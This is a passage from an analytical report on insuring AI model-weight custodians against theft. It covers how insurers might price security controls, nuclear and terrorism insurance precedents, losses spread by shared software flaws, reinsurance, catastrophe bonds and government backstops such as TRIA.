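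To offer a fair discount for a control, an insurer has to know how much the control reduces theft. Suppose custodians without the control suffer thefts at 2% a year and otherwise identical custodians with it at 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need about 2,350 custodian-years of records from each group. It would expect those records to include 47 thefts without the control and 23 or 24 with it. With 20 custodians in each group, collecting the records would take more than a century. If custodians discovered only one theft in four, collecting enough records would take about four times as long.

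A more effective control would produce a measurable difference sooner. The control Larkfield considered in the first section cuts the rate from 5% to 1%, and detecting that drop would take roughly 300 custodian-years in each group. With 20 custodians per group, that is still about 15 years, by which time the control would probably be obsolete.

### Estimates built from parts

An engineer can instead estimate the chance of theft by listing the routes to the weights, dividing each route into steps, and judging how often an attacker would get through each step. Suppose attackers make four serious attempts a year to reach Larkfield's weights with a stolen password. One in ten attempts gets into the office network. One in five of those reaches an administrator's machine, one in four of those gets past the hardware key and the second approver, and half of those get the file out before anyone notices.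 The chance of theft by this route is then 4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 1% a year. If routes through an employee and through a supplier add half a percentage point each, the total is 2%.

Unlike a claims record, this model puts a value on each control. If better approval rules let only one attacker in twenty through the third step, the password route falls to 0.2% and the total to 1.2%. With $50 million at stake, that would save Larkfield's insurer an average of $400,000 a year.

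But errors multiply as well. If each of the four fractions should have been 50% larger, the password route would carry a 5% risk instead of 1%. Overlooking a route always makes the total too low, as Wood argued in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* about the American government's 1975 study of reactor accidents. The problem is worse with thieves than with reactors, because thieves look for routes the engineers missed. Closing one route may also send more attackers down another.

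GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, advised the nuclear regulator not to use such models as the sole or main basis for its decisions, because so few accidents had happened to test them against. It recommended using them alongside ordinary engineering methods. An underwriter could likewise use the model to compare controls, but be much more cautious about its estimate of the total risk.

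Near misses can supply some of the missing data. Nuclear engineers study precursors, events that would have damaged a reactor's core if something else had also gone wrong. They estimate the probability that each one would have led to core damage, then add up the probabilities. If custodians reported ten stolen administrator passwords in 50 custodian-years, and each had a 5% chance of leading to a theft of weights, the expected number of thefts would be 0.5, or 1% a year for each custodian. This method would require custodians to report their near misses honestly, and someone would still have to choose the 5% figure.

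A model divided among several hosts should produce more near misses than thefts. In the two-of-three scheme from the first section, where each host has an independent 5% chance of a breach each year, thieves would get at least one share in about 14% of years but two or more in only 0.7%. An insurer could therefore learn how well individual hosts protect their shares before a model is stolen. It would learn much less about how often a single flaw exposes two hosts at once, and such shared flaws could account for most of the risk.

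### Experts, tests and a charge for doubt

Experts can estimate the numbers that the records lack, but the insurer has to combine their answers. Suppose five experts put the annual chance of a theft at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The median is 1%, but the average is 2.9%, about two-thirds of which comes from the 10% estimate. On a $500 million limit, the median implies an expected cost of $5 million a year and the average almost $15 million.

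The insurer could first ask the experts questions whose answers it can check, such as how many of last year's attack tests reached the model weights, and then rely more on the experts who answered well. This would also expose the overconfident ones. But an expert who predicts test results well might still be bad at predicting what a foreign intelligence agency will do.

Tests can also provide data directly. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers of AI agents set prices using performance test scores instead of claims. An insurer of custodians could do the same with attack tests. If testers succeed in 20% of their attempts at hosts without a control and 10% at hosts with it, about 200 attempts in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Ten hosts that each allowed 20 attempts could supply the data for one group in a year, provided the attempts were really different. Insurers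 could therefore identify useful controls much sooner from tests than from claims. They couldn't calculate the annual chance of theft from the test results alone, because it also depends on how many thieves try and how skilled they are.

Whatever method it uses, the insurer will be unsure of the result and will probably add a charge, called an ambiguity loading, for that uncertainty. A 1% estimate implies the same expected cost whether it comes from thousands of claims or from five experts, but the experts' estimate could be wrong for every custodian at once. In the example with the $500 million limit, the insurer might add a fifth of the difference between the $5 million estimate and the $30 million upper bound, which would raise the price from $5 million to $10 million before expenses.

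This loading gives a custodian a reason to reveal more about its security. If the insurer lowered its upper bound from 6% to 3% after inspections and attack tests, the loading would fall from $5 million to $2 million, even if the best estimate stayed at 1%. The custodian would save $3 million a year, but the weights would be safer only if the tests also found weaknesses and the custodian fixed them.

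### What a theft would cost

The size of the loss is as uncertain as its likelihood. Training cost is the easiest figure to find, but it measures roughly what a thief saves. The developer may lose the extra revenue that comes from its lead over competitors.

The extra revenue from a model's lead can disappear quickly without any theft. Suppose the lead earns its developer an extra $50 million in the first month, and competition reduces that amount by 10% each month. A theft that ended the lead on the first day would cost the developer $500 million, while one that ended it a year later would cost about $140 million. The underwriter would therefore need to know the model's age and track competitors' releases during the policy year.

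The loss from a stolen model also depends on what anyone can download for free. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which it says trails the best American models but beats some of them at certain tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A thief has little reason to steal an old model that is no better than one he can download. If he wants to attack a hospital, he can already strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so the theft adds only the harm that the downloaded model couldn't have helped him do. This extra harm might be close to zero for most models and enormous for the newest ones.

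Losses like this have a heavy tail, which means that a few extreme cases account for much of the average. Suppose that 90% of thefts cost $50 million each, 9% cost $500 million and 1% cost $20 billion. The average is $290 million, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the $20 billion thefts. If those made up 2% of thefts and the $50 million ones 89%, the average would rise to about $490 million.

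A $500 million limit removes most of this uncertainty for the insurer. Even if its customer were legally liable for the full loss, the insurer would pay an average of $95 million per theft in the first case and just under $100 million in the second. The limit makes the policy easier to price, but it gives the insurer almost no reason to find out whether the chance of a $20 billion loss is 1% or 2%.

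### Nuclear premiums before and after Three Mile Island

Trout thinks insurers can price a rare catastrophe if they know it is possible. His best example is nuclear power. He cites a 1981 study that found insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, when the latest official estimate was one in 20,000. He adds that a 1992 analysis of accident data showed the insurers were closer to the truth.

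| Estimate | One serious accident in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | About 1,700 reactor-years | The price of the highest layer of liability cover |
| Official study, 1975 | About 20,000 reactor-years | An engineering model of core melts |
| Premiums in 1981 | About 400 reactor-years | Prices of liability and property policies |
| Record to early 1981 | 416 or 517 reactor-years | One accident, at Three Mile Island |

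The figure of one in 400 comes from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), which estimated what operators would have to pay to insure the cost of closing down damaged reactors. Chernick and colleagues worked backwards from premiums. For example, some operators paid $1 million a year for $300 million of property cover. The researchers subtracted 30% for expenses and assumed three-quarters of the rest was for losses that would use up the whole limit. That left $525,000 a year, enough to pay for one such loss every 571 years. They adjusted the results for investment income, refunds and rising limits, compared them with other policies, and settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750.

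These premiums were set in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The three-quarters also came from past losses, most of them from that accident. By then the common type of American reactor had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 counting only the larger ones, with one accident bad enough to close a reactor. An insurer could have calculated roughly one in 400 from that record alone, without predicting anything.

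Even with this short record, the accident rate depended on which reactors were counted. Adding six power reactors of unusual designs would have brought in a second accident, at Fermi 1 in Michigan, and raised the rate to one in 270. Chernick and colleagues left them out because they doubted that much could be learned about ordinary reactors from those designs. An underwriter would similarly have to decide whether to count the Meta and Mistral leaks.

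Chernick and colleagues also warned that their results and the official estimate were "not strictly comparable", because the official figure counted only melted cores and an accident can be very expensive without melting the core. Still, they calculated that if insurers had believed the official figure, liability cover would have cost about $12,700 a year for each reactor, even if every melt used up the full limit. The actual average premium was $380,000.

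Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test. According to Wood, Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, analysed them in 1973 for a licensing hearing about Three Mile Island. Insurers charged $1,000 for each million dollars of cover in the highest layer, and about 58% of the premium was available for claims. Insurers would break even if an accident large enough to use that layer happened once in about 1,700 reactor-years.

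Insurers settled the damage claims from the Three Mile Island accident for $25 million. Wood calculates that the earlier premiums implied an accident of that size once in about 1,060 reactor-years, while the official study implied one in 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. If the official study had been right, the chance of such an accident by then would have been 1.5%. The insurers were wrong by a factor of about two and the official study by a factor of 66, though one accident is not enough to measure either error precisely. This supports Trout better than the 1981 figure does, because the insurers had set the price before the accident.

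But Wood also explains why a premium isn't a forecast. Nuclear insurers had so few accidents to learn from that they set their prices by judgment. A price of $1,000 per million dollars of cover shows that they would accept the risk for that amount, but they might have thought the risk much lower and wanted a large reward for taking it. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less. If that was why they charged $1,000, the price reflected the cost of capital and was close to the real accident rate partly by luck.

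The same caution applies to the prices that insurers mentioned to Trout for covering AI developers, 6% to 10% of the limit each year. After a 30% deduction for expenses, those prices would cover a full loss every 14 to 24 years. The insurers may be charging extra because they don't know how often catastrophes will happen, rather than because they expect them that often.

The later data that Trout cites are less direct than a count of accidents. NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992) used precursors, or near misses, so its results depend on engineers' judgments about how close each one came to disaster. According to NRC (1983), the operators' own institute concluded in 1982 that an earlier study of this kind had overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of thirty. The institute's figure was also flawed, because the institute counted the reactor-years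 up to 1982 but none of the near misses after 1979, and gave credit for repairs prompted by Three Mile Island before they were made.

American operators have since run about 100 reactors for more than 45 years without another accident on that scale. A yearly rate of one in 400 per reactor would have produced about eleven. Reactors became safer after 1979, so this doesn't prove that the insurers were wrong in 1981, but an insurer that had kept using that figure would have overcharged for decades. The nuclear record suggests that insurers were less overconfident than the government's engineers, but it doesn't show that they could measure the risk accurately.

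### Terrorism and the risks nobody considered

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Trout, drawing on studies by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and others, reports that before September 2001 American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, the largest insured loss in history at the time. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

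Trout explains the difference by separating known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Insurers know that the first kind of risk exists but not how large it is, and he thinks they price it competently. The second kind never occurs to them, so they charge nothing for it. His examples of both come from COVID-19. Life insurers had models of epidemics and came through fairly well. Business interruption insurers hadn't planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily, and some learned only in court that their policies covered pandemics.

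This distinction is easier to apply after a loss than before it. Trout notes that terrorist attacks before 2001 had caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage and that American insurers hardly reacted. They knew about the risk and still didn't price it, perhaps because nobody had seen a loss on the scale of September 2001. Insurers also knew about ransomware but misjudged its growth. Trout blames the pandemic for cyber insurers' high loss ratios in 2020 and 2021, but claims had started to rise in 2019. Insurers may therefore charge too little to cover the theft of model weights, even if they know it could happen.

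Schwarcz and Wolff mainly question whether insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, and Trout concedes that good results across a whole market reveal little about that. Suppose an insurer covers 20 custodians and charges each for a 2% risk, but five have a 6% risk and the other fifteen about 0.7%. The premiums would cover the expected claims, so the insurer could stay in business for years. But the careless five would pay a third of what they should, and the careful fifteen would pay about three times what they should and might stop buying insurance. If all fifteen left, the insurer would be charging the remaining five for a 2% risk when their actual risk is 6%.

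With so few thefts, the insurer could never tell from claims which five were careless, but it might be able to tell from attack tests and inspections. Trout's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is therefore strongest where the insurer can test the custodian's defences and where it understands the losses, such as the cost of an investigation or a contractual payment to the developer.

Catastrophic harm to outsiders is the hardest part to price, because it depends on what future models will be able to do and who steals them. Trout suggests that the law could make insurers of AI developers search systematically for new threats, much as the federal terrorism insurance programme does for terrorism. That might stop insurers from leaving a threat out of the price, but they would still have to guess how likely it was. Specialist firms have sold models of terrorist attacks since 2001. Trout reports that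 underwriters who use them are very unsure of the results but think the models are better than nothing.

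## Whether insurers could carry a correlated catastrophe

An insurer could price every custodian's risk correctly and still go bankrupt if five custodians lost their weights in the same week. Accumulation is insurers' term for a build-up of policies that a single event could trigger together. A flaw in a chip, login service or cloud platform could expose many custodians' model weights at once. Or a thief could use one stolen model against thousands of companies, which would each claim on their own policies.

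Insurers talk less about model theft than about a popular model failing and giving every company that uses it a reason to claim, but both could leave them with many claims at once. Trout and colleagues say that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one faulty model.

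### Five custodians and one shared flaw

Suppose one insurer covers five custodians for $1 billion each. Each custodian has a 2% chance a year of a theft that uses up its full coverage, so the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year on average. It also needs capital, money that investors put at risk to pay claims in bad years. It wants enough to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard in the European Union's solvency rules, and its investors expect a return of 8% a year.

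If the thefts are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4%, so $1 billion is enough for 99.5% of years. Premiums provide the first $100 million and capital provides the other $900 million, which costs $72 million a year to hold.

Suppose that half of each custodian's 2% annual risk of theft comes from a flaw in software that all five use. Each custodian's risk of theft is unchanged, and claims still average about $100 million a year. But in one year in a hundred, thieves use the flaw to rob all five, and the insurer owes $5 billion.

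| | Independent thefts | Half the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss the insurer must be able to survive | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Capital needed | $900 million | $4.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $72 million | $392 million |
| Total premium, before running costs | $172 million | $492 million |
| Premium as a share of the limits | 3.4% | 9.8% |

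The shared flaw nearly triples the price, to $492 million, without making any one custodian more likely to lose its weights. Five separate insurers, each covering one custodian and with no other business, would charge the same total. Pooling normally saves money because the members rarely claim together, but the flaw removes that saving. The price is 9.8% of the limits, close to the top of the 6% to 10% range that insurers mentioned to Trout, although they may have reached their figures another way.

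A large insurer could charge less, because the capital it holds against hurricanes is usually available to pay for a model theft. This works only if the claims don't arrive together. A flaw in a popular login service that let thieves steal a model could also let them into banks and hospitals, so the insurer might face heavy claims on its ordinary cyber policies in the same week.

Accumulation gives the insurer a strong reason to want custodians to differ. Suppose the five could cut each custodian's chance of theft from 2% to 1% either by tightening their own defences or by each running different software. Tighter defences would lower the total premium only to $446 million, because the insurer would still need almost $5 billion of capital for the shared flaw. Different software would lower it to $126 million, so the insurer could offer discounts of up to $366 million a year for variety. A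 model divided among several hosts needs the same variety, because in a two-of-three scheme a flaw shared by two hosts is enough to lose the model.

But only an insurer that covered several of the custodians would offer these discounts. For an insurer with one customer, either measure would cut the chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, so the insurer would reward both equally.

The insurer would also have to estimate the chance of a shared flaw correctly. If it put that chance at 0.4% a year instead of 1%, and attributed the rest of the 2% to separate thefts, it would prepare for a loss of $2 billion and charge $252 million. Insurers couldn't tell from claims records which figure was right, and the one that believed the lower figure would win the business. If thieves then used the flaw, that insurer would have less than half the money it owed.

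### What insurers have paid, and what they might have to pay

Munich Re put the worldwide cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in premiums in 2025 and expects about $28 billion by 2030, according to Reuters. The $5 billion loss in the example would equal about a third of the 2025 premiums. American cyber insurers spent 53% of their premiums on claims that year. If the same were true worldwide, the extra loss would raise the figure to about 86%, before running costs. That would be a bad year for the industry, but not a ruinous one if many insurers shared the loss.

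The table compares the example with past losses and modelled extremes that Trout collects. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used ransomware that spread by itself between computers with the same Windows flaw.

| Event or estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $60 million |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $3 billion |
| Five custodians with a shared flaw (invented) | $5 billion |
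| American cyber scenarios, estimated in 2019 | $23.8 billion |
| American cyber loss expected once in 250 years, estimated in 2023 | $30 billion |
| British cyber scenarios, estimated in 2022 | £29 billion |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | $32.5 billion |

The modelled figures come from different methods. In some scenarios, total economic damage, including uninsured losses, exceeds $1 trillion over five years. Even the figures for insured losses are around ten times the largest cyber loss so far. A $30 billion loss would be about four times American insurers' annual cyber premiums, so they would have to pay most of it from capital that also supports their other policies.

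Trout thinks insurers have priced cyber catastrophes fairly well. American cyber insurers' loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, the year of WannaCry and NotPetya. Among insurers that took the largest and most complicated risks, only about the worst-performing 5% paid out more than they earned between 2015 and 2017, and most of those recovered within two years.

The 2017 ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because the cyber insurers' results wouldn't include Merck's claim, which was nearly half of the estimated insured loss from NotPetya but went to property insurers. Trout also notes that careful exclusions and low limits contributed to the cyber insurers' profits, so they may have survived partly because their policies covered little.

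The closest match to a flaw shared by several custodians is the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which spies hid code in an update to the company's network software. Thousands of organisations installed the update, including American government agencies. Trout mentions that the losses were largely uninsured, so the attack provides little evidence about whether insurers could pay for the secret copying of information from many companies at once. It does confirm that one supplier can expose many companies.

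The insurance industry has enough money to offer a custodian far more cover than it does now. According to CSIS, a large company can buy several billion dollars of cover in mature lines such as property. But Trout expects that insurers won't offer an AI developer a catastrophe policy much above $500 million, half the limit in the example. Insurers hold back partly because they can't tell how many of their other policies the same catastrophe would trigger.

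Experience might not raise the limit on cover much. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers offers about as much cover, adjusted for inflation, as it did in 1957, despite almost seventy years with few large claims. Unusually, though, its monopoly lets it recover a large loss from later premiums without a rival undercutting it. In the example, the insurer collects $392 million a year more than its average claims. If it could borrow $5 billion without interest, repaying the loan from that surplus would take almost thirteen years, and the custodians would have to stay with the insurer throughout.

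### One stolen model and thousands of claims

The other kind of accumulation mostly affects insurers that never covered the custodian. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to break into 4,000 companies, which claim an average of $1.5 million each from their own cyber insurers. The claims would total $6 billion, and an insurer with 5% of the market would pay $300 million. The custodian's insurer would pay at most its $1 billion limit, and only if the custodian was liable. The victims' insurers could try to recover what they paid from the custodian through subrogation, but they would compete for that $1 billion and whatever else the custodian owned.

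The victims' insurers therefore have a reason to care how well the custodian guards the weights. A control that cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of theft by one percentage point would save them an average of $60 million a year in total. An insurer with a 5% share would save only $3 million, so it would not pay for the control alone. A reinsurer that had taken on a fifth of the total loss would save $12 million and might pay for it. But the reinsurer has no contract with the custodian, so it would have to persuade the insurers to act for it or pay the custodian directly.

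CSIS draws too sharp a contrast between AI and ordinary cyber risk when it says that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software. NotPetya spread from one accounting program to companies around the world. A stolen model could be harder for insurers to contain than a faulty update or a computer worm. A software company can withdraw an update and users can patch the flaw a worm exploits, but the developer can't withdraw the thief's copy of a model. Criminals could keep using it for years, against companies that had never dealt with the developer.

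Insurers could also survive such a loss and then stop selling cover. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. This is a worst case, not a forecast. They compare it with 2001, when the loss of terrorism cover held up construction and grounded aircraft. If insurers were also acting as security regulators, their withdrawal would end their inspections and policy conditions soon after a catastrophe had shown the need for them.

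### Exclusions and low limits

The simplest way for an insurer to avoid ruin is to exclude the catastrophe from its coverage. Reuters reported in August 2026 that some insurers were discussing exclusions for events in which a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. In the five-custodian example, excluding thefts through the shared flaw would cut the total premium from $492 million to $126 million, which is what it would be if the flaw didn't exist.

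Such an exclusion would leave the flaw in place and remove the insurer's reason to offer a discount for fixing it. Custodians would then bear the risk themselves, which would remove moral hazard for those rich enough to cover the loss. A custodian that was liable for the full $1 billion, and could pay it, would save an average of $10 million a year by replacing the shared software. A custodian with only $300 million to lose would save $3 million a year, and so would have too little reason to replace it.

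Insurers have used exclusions to change behaviour before. In the late 1990s, as Trout recounts, they excluded losses from the Y2K problem, the inability of many computer programs to handle dates after 1999, and pressed customers to repair their systems. But everyone knew the deadline, and engineers knew what to repair. A custodian can't repair a flaw that only a thief has found, although it can avoid depending on the same product as every other custodian.

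Such an exclusion would also cause disputes after a theft. The insurer would want to show that the thief had used the shared flaw, while the custodian would want to show that the thief had got in another way. If the logs were incomplete, a court might have to decide which of them should pay $1 billion.

Low limits still give the insurer a financial stake in every theft, but a smaller one. With limits of $200 million instead of $1 billion, the insurer could lose at most $1 billion to the shared flaw. Every premium and discount in the example would fall by four-fifths, so the reward for variety would drop from $366 million a year to about $73 million. That may still be enough to pay for different login services, but probably not for different chips.

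### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Reinsurance spreads a loss over more companies, but it doesn't make the loss less likely or smaller. CSIS argues that it stops working when claims are correlated, because reinsurers rely on quiet years elsewhere to offset losses in one place. This overstates the problem, since reinsurers do cover hurricanes, which damage thousands of houses at once. But a hurricane in Florida won't reach Japan, while a flaw in software that companies use in both countries could cause losses in both.

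Passing on the risk also weakens the insurer's reason to inspect. Suppose an insurer keeps 20% of every loss and reinsurers take the other 80%, along with 80% of the premium. An inspection programme that costs $10 million a year and prevents $20 million of claims would save the insurer only $4 million, so it wouldn't run the programme unless the reinsurers shared the cost or demanded it. Reinsurers have more reason than most insurers to ask about shared suppliers, because they can see which risks appear in several insurers' portfolios. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to track their exposure to AI and to commission models of how a catastrophe might unfold.

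Contracts also have to define what counts as one event. Suppose a reinsurer has agreed to pay whatever an insurer loses above $100 million in any one event, and the insurer receives 200 claims of $1.5 million each from attacks that used the same stolen model. The reinsurer pays $200 million of the $300 million if the theft makes them one event, and nothing if each attack is a separate event. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider stating in advance which common causes make a group of claims one event. Any such definition would be hard to apply when many criminals use the same stolen model over several years.

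Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. An insurer, or a company that wants cover for itself, sets up a separate company, which sells perhaps $1 billion of bonds and holds the money in safe assets. The buyers earn interest but lose their money to that insurer or company if the disaster defined in the contract happens before the bonds mature. Trout cites a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds to cover earthquakes. He and his co-authors include the bonds among the ways to cover the most extreme AI risks.

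A bond has a clear advantage over an insurer's promise because the money is already there when the disaster happens. But the contract needs a trigger that both sides can check. Independent seismologists measure an earthquake within minutes, whereas a theft of weights might not be discovered until after the bonds had matured and investors had been repaid. A bond could instead pay when insured losses from attacks with a stolen model passed a set total, but somebody would then have to prove which model the attackers had used.

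The bonds' effect on security would depend on how security affected their price. If investors accepted a lower interest rate when the five custodians used different software, the issuer would have a reason to arrange for them to do so. If investors saw only a general report on AI risk, a careful custodian and a careless one would pay the same rate. An insurer that sold the worst of its risk to investors would have less of its own money at stake, so it would have less reason to inspect custodians, as happens with reinsurance. Investors could require the insurer to keep part of every loss.

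### Terrorism cover after 2001

Insurers and reinsurers abandoned terrorism risk after September 2001, according to an American Bankers Association letter quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). In 2002, Congress created a public backstop through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and in return the government promises to pay part of the largest losses.

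The government shares losses only if the Treasury Secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism and the losses pass a threshold. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the relevant lines. Above that, it pays 20% of its losses and the government pays 80%. Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion in premiums and a certified attack costs it $1.4 billion. It pays the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, a total of $600 million, and the government pays $800 million. The government can later recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders.

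Insurers pay nothing in advance for TRIA's protection, so it weakens the link between risk and price. If a precaution cut the annual chance of the $1.4 billion loss by one percentage point, it would prevent an average of $14 million in losses a year, but the insurer would save only $6 million and could discount the premium by at most that amount. CSIS notes that Trout and colleagues regard TRIA as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The deductible and the insurer's 20% share limit this effect because the insurer still bears part of even a very large loss.

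TRIA has kept terrorism insurance available, but how well it would pay claims is untested. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that no certified event has ever triggered it. The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it, and the Senate passed its own bill on September 28. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that both bills would add seven years but set different thresholds, so Congress still has to agree on one version.

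Certification is a weak point. The House bill would require the Treasury to announce publicly within 30 days that it had begun to consider an event, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). Insurers and their customers could still wait much longer for a decision.

Much of the demand for terrorism insurance comes from lenders. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners of commercial buildings, says that when the programme backing this insurance lapsed for two weeks around New Year 2015, some borrowers fell into technical default on their loans. BOMA was lobbying to extend the programme, so it had reason to stress the damage. But the episode shows how lenders' requirements can make a backstop matter to people who never expect to make a claim. A bank that financed a data centre could similarly require insurance for the model weights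 inside it, although it would probably care more about the building.

TRIA already applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. It would seldom help with stolen weights, because the law requires an act that is violent or dangerous to people, property or infrastructure and that aims to coerce the public or the government. A spy who copies a model meets neither condition, and a gang that attacks hospitals for ransom fails the second because it wants money. A terrorist group that used a stolen model against the power grid might qualify, but the backstop would then help the victims' insurers, and the custodian's insurer only if the custodian was liable. Britain's Pool Re, a government-backed reinsurance pool, has similar limits. Insurers and the government created it in 1993 after Irish Republican Army bombings in London, and since 2018 it has covered physical damage from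 cyberterrorism, which does not include the copying of a file.

### A backstop for AI losses

CSIS proposes a separate American backstop for AI catastrophes, with three layers like those of Price-Anderson. Using rough figures from Trout and colleagues, it suggests private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses above that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law now but wait for data on AI incidents before setting its terms.

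This order protects incentives better than TRIA does. Suppose a theft led to $10.5 billion of insured damage and five custodians funded the pool equally. Private insurers would pay $500 million, each custodian would pay $2 billion, and taxpayers would pay nothing. Each custodian would therefore have good reason to ask beforehand how the others protected their weights. With a hundred members, each would pay only $100 million and have much less reason to ask.

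CSIS also thinks Price-Anderson would need heavy changes for AI, because reactors are few and in known places, whereas companies use AI models in millions of business processes. This objection is weaker for custody, because the most advanced models also have few custodians and a government could list their sites, even if it couldn't predict where a thief would use a stolen copy.

The definition of a catastrophe would need more work. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance a category of model failure, a loss threshold and an official who certifies the event, so that insurers don't spend years in court as they did over NotPetya. But a stolen model that helps a gang attack a hospital may have done exactly what its user asked, which isn't a model failure. Unless Congress named theft explicitly, the backstop might not cover the losses.

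Some scholars doubt that insurers need a government backstop. CSIS cites Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that fears about whether insurers can cover AI are exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a market will develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop will never pay and so will cost nothing. That isn't quite true, because even before anyone claims, a custodian that expects taxpayers to bear everything above a certain sum has less reason to prevent a larger loss.

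The same problem exists without a backstop if everyone expects the government to rescue the victims or the company. Trout calls this charity hazard. A formal backstop could improve on that expectation by charging custodians for the protection and setting conditions, such as a minimum level of security or a requirement that hosts sharing a model use different login services. He thinks a well-designed backstop could work like a tax on the risk that private insurers can't carry, but a badly designed one would create severe moral hazard. He suggests prediction markets might one day help the government set the price, but says they are not ready.

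### How much a small insured layer can do

Under any of these schemes, private insurers would carry only the first part of the loss. Some people in the industry think even a small policy is useful because the insurer has examined the risk and put its own money behind its judgment, which amounts to an audit, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Insurers sell such policies to the largest AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors. But a company that buys a policy for reassurance wants to pass the examination, and will prefer the insurer that asks least. The premium also restricts how thorough the insurer can be. At 8% of the coverage limit, a $50 million policy brings in $4 million a year, which has to pay for claims and capital as well as inspectors.

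The $5 million control from earlier sections cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. An insurer responsible for the first $100 million of damage would save only $1 million a year in expected claims, so it would not want the control. An insurer responsible for the first $500 million, the size of layer that CSIS proposes, would save $5 million. That would only just justify the control, even if a theft would do $20 billion of damage and the control was worth $200 million a year to the public. Either insurer would have reason to demand cheaper measures, such as hardware keys and the removal of forgotten accounts.

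An insurer with a small first layer also has little reason to care how bad a theft would be. Suppose a custodian holds nine old models and one that could help an attacker cause a catastrophe. If the theft of any one of them would use up the $500 million layer, the insurer saves as much by protecting an old model as by protecting the dangerous one. It therefore has no reason to ask the custodian to keep the dangerous model at fewer sites or behind stronger defences.

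Having the insurer pay 5% of every loss up to $10 billion, instead of the first $500 million, would help with this. Its largest possible payment would still be $500 million.

| Damage from the theft | Insurer pays the first $500 million | Insurer pays 5% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $25 million |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

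A measure that cut the loss from a theft from $10 billion to $1 billion would save the insurer $450 million under the percentage arrangement and nothing under the ordinary one. But the percentage arrangement would give the insurer much less reason to care about smaller losses, so a policy could combine the two, as TRIA does with its deductible and its 20% share.

Trout makes a related argument for accepting some upper limit on liability. He thinks that beyond a certain level of damage, the prospect of a larger loss would probably not make policyholders and their insurers much more careful, so a high enough cap would create little moral hazard. This is plausible for a company that has already done everything it can afford, but it doesn't justify a $500 million cap for developers that could pay many times as much.

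How closely an insurer inspects also depends on whether a loss could ruin it. An insurer with $1 billion of capital would examine a $500 million policy very closely, because one theft could cause its financial regulators to step in. An insurer with $50 billion might treat the same policy as a routine risk. Splitting the policy equally among twenty insurers would make each of them safer, but each would have only $25 million at stake and a reason to leave the inspection to the others. They could appoint one insurer to inspect for all of them, provided it kept a large enough share of the policy to care about the result.

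The public would still carry the losses above the private layers, so it would need its own way to influence security. A government that charged each custodian according to its risk would have to judge how well the custodian guarded its weights, and hire from the same small group of experts as the insurers. If it charged every custodian the same, the private layer would be the only part of the scheme that rewarded better security.
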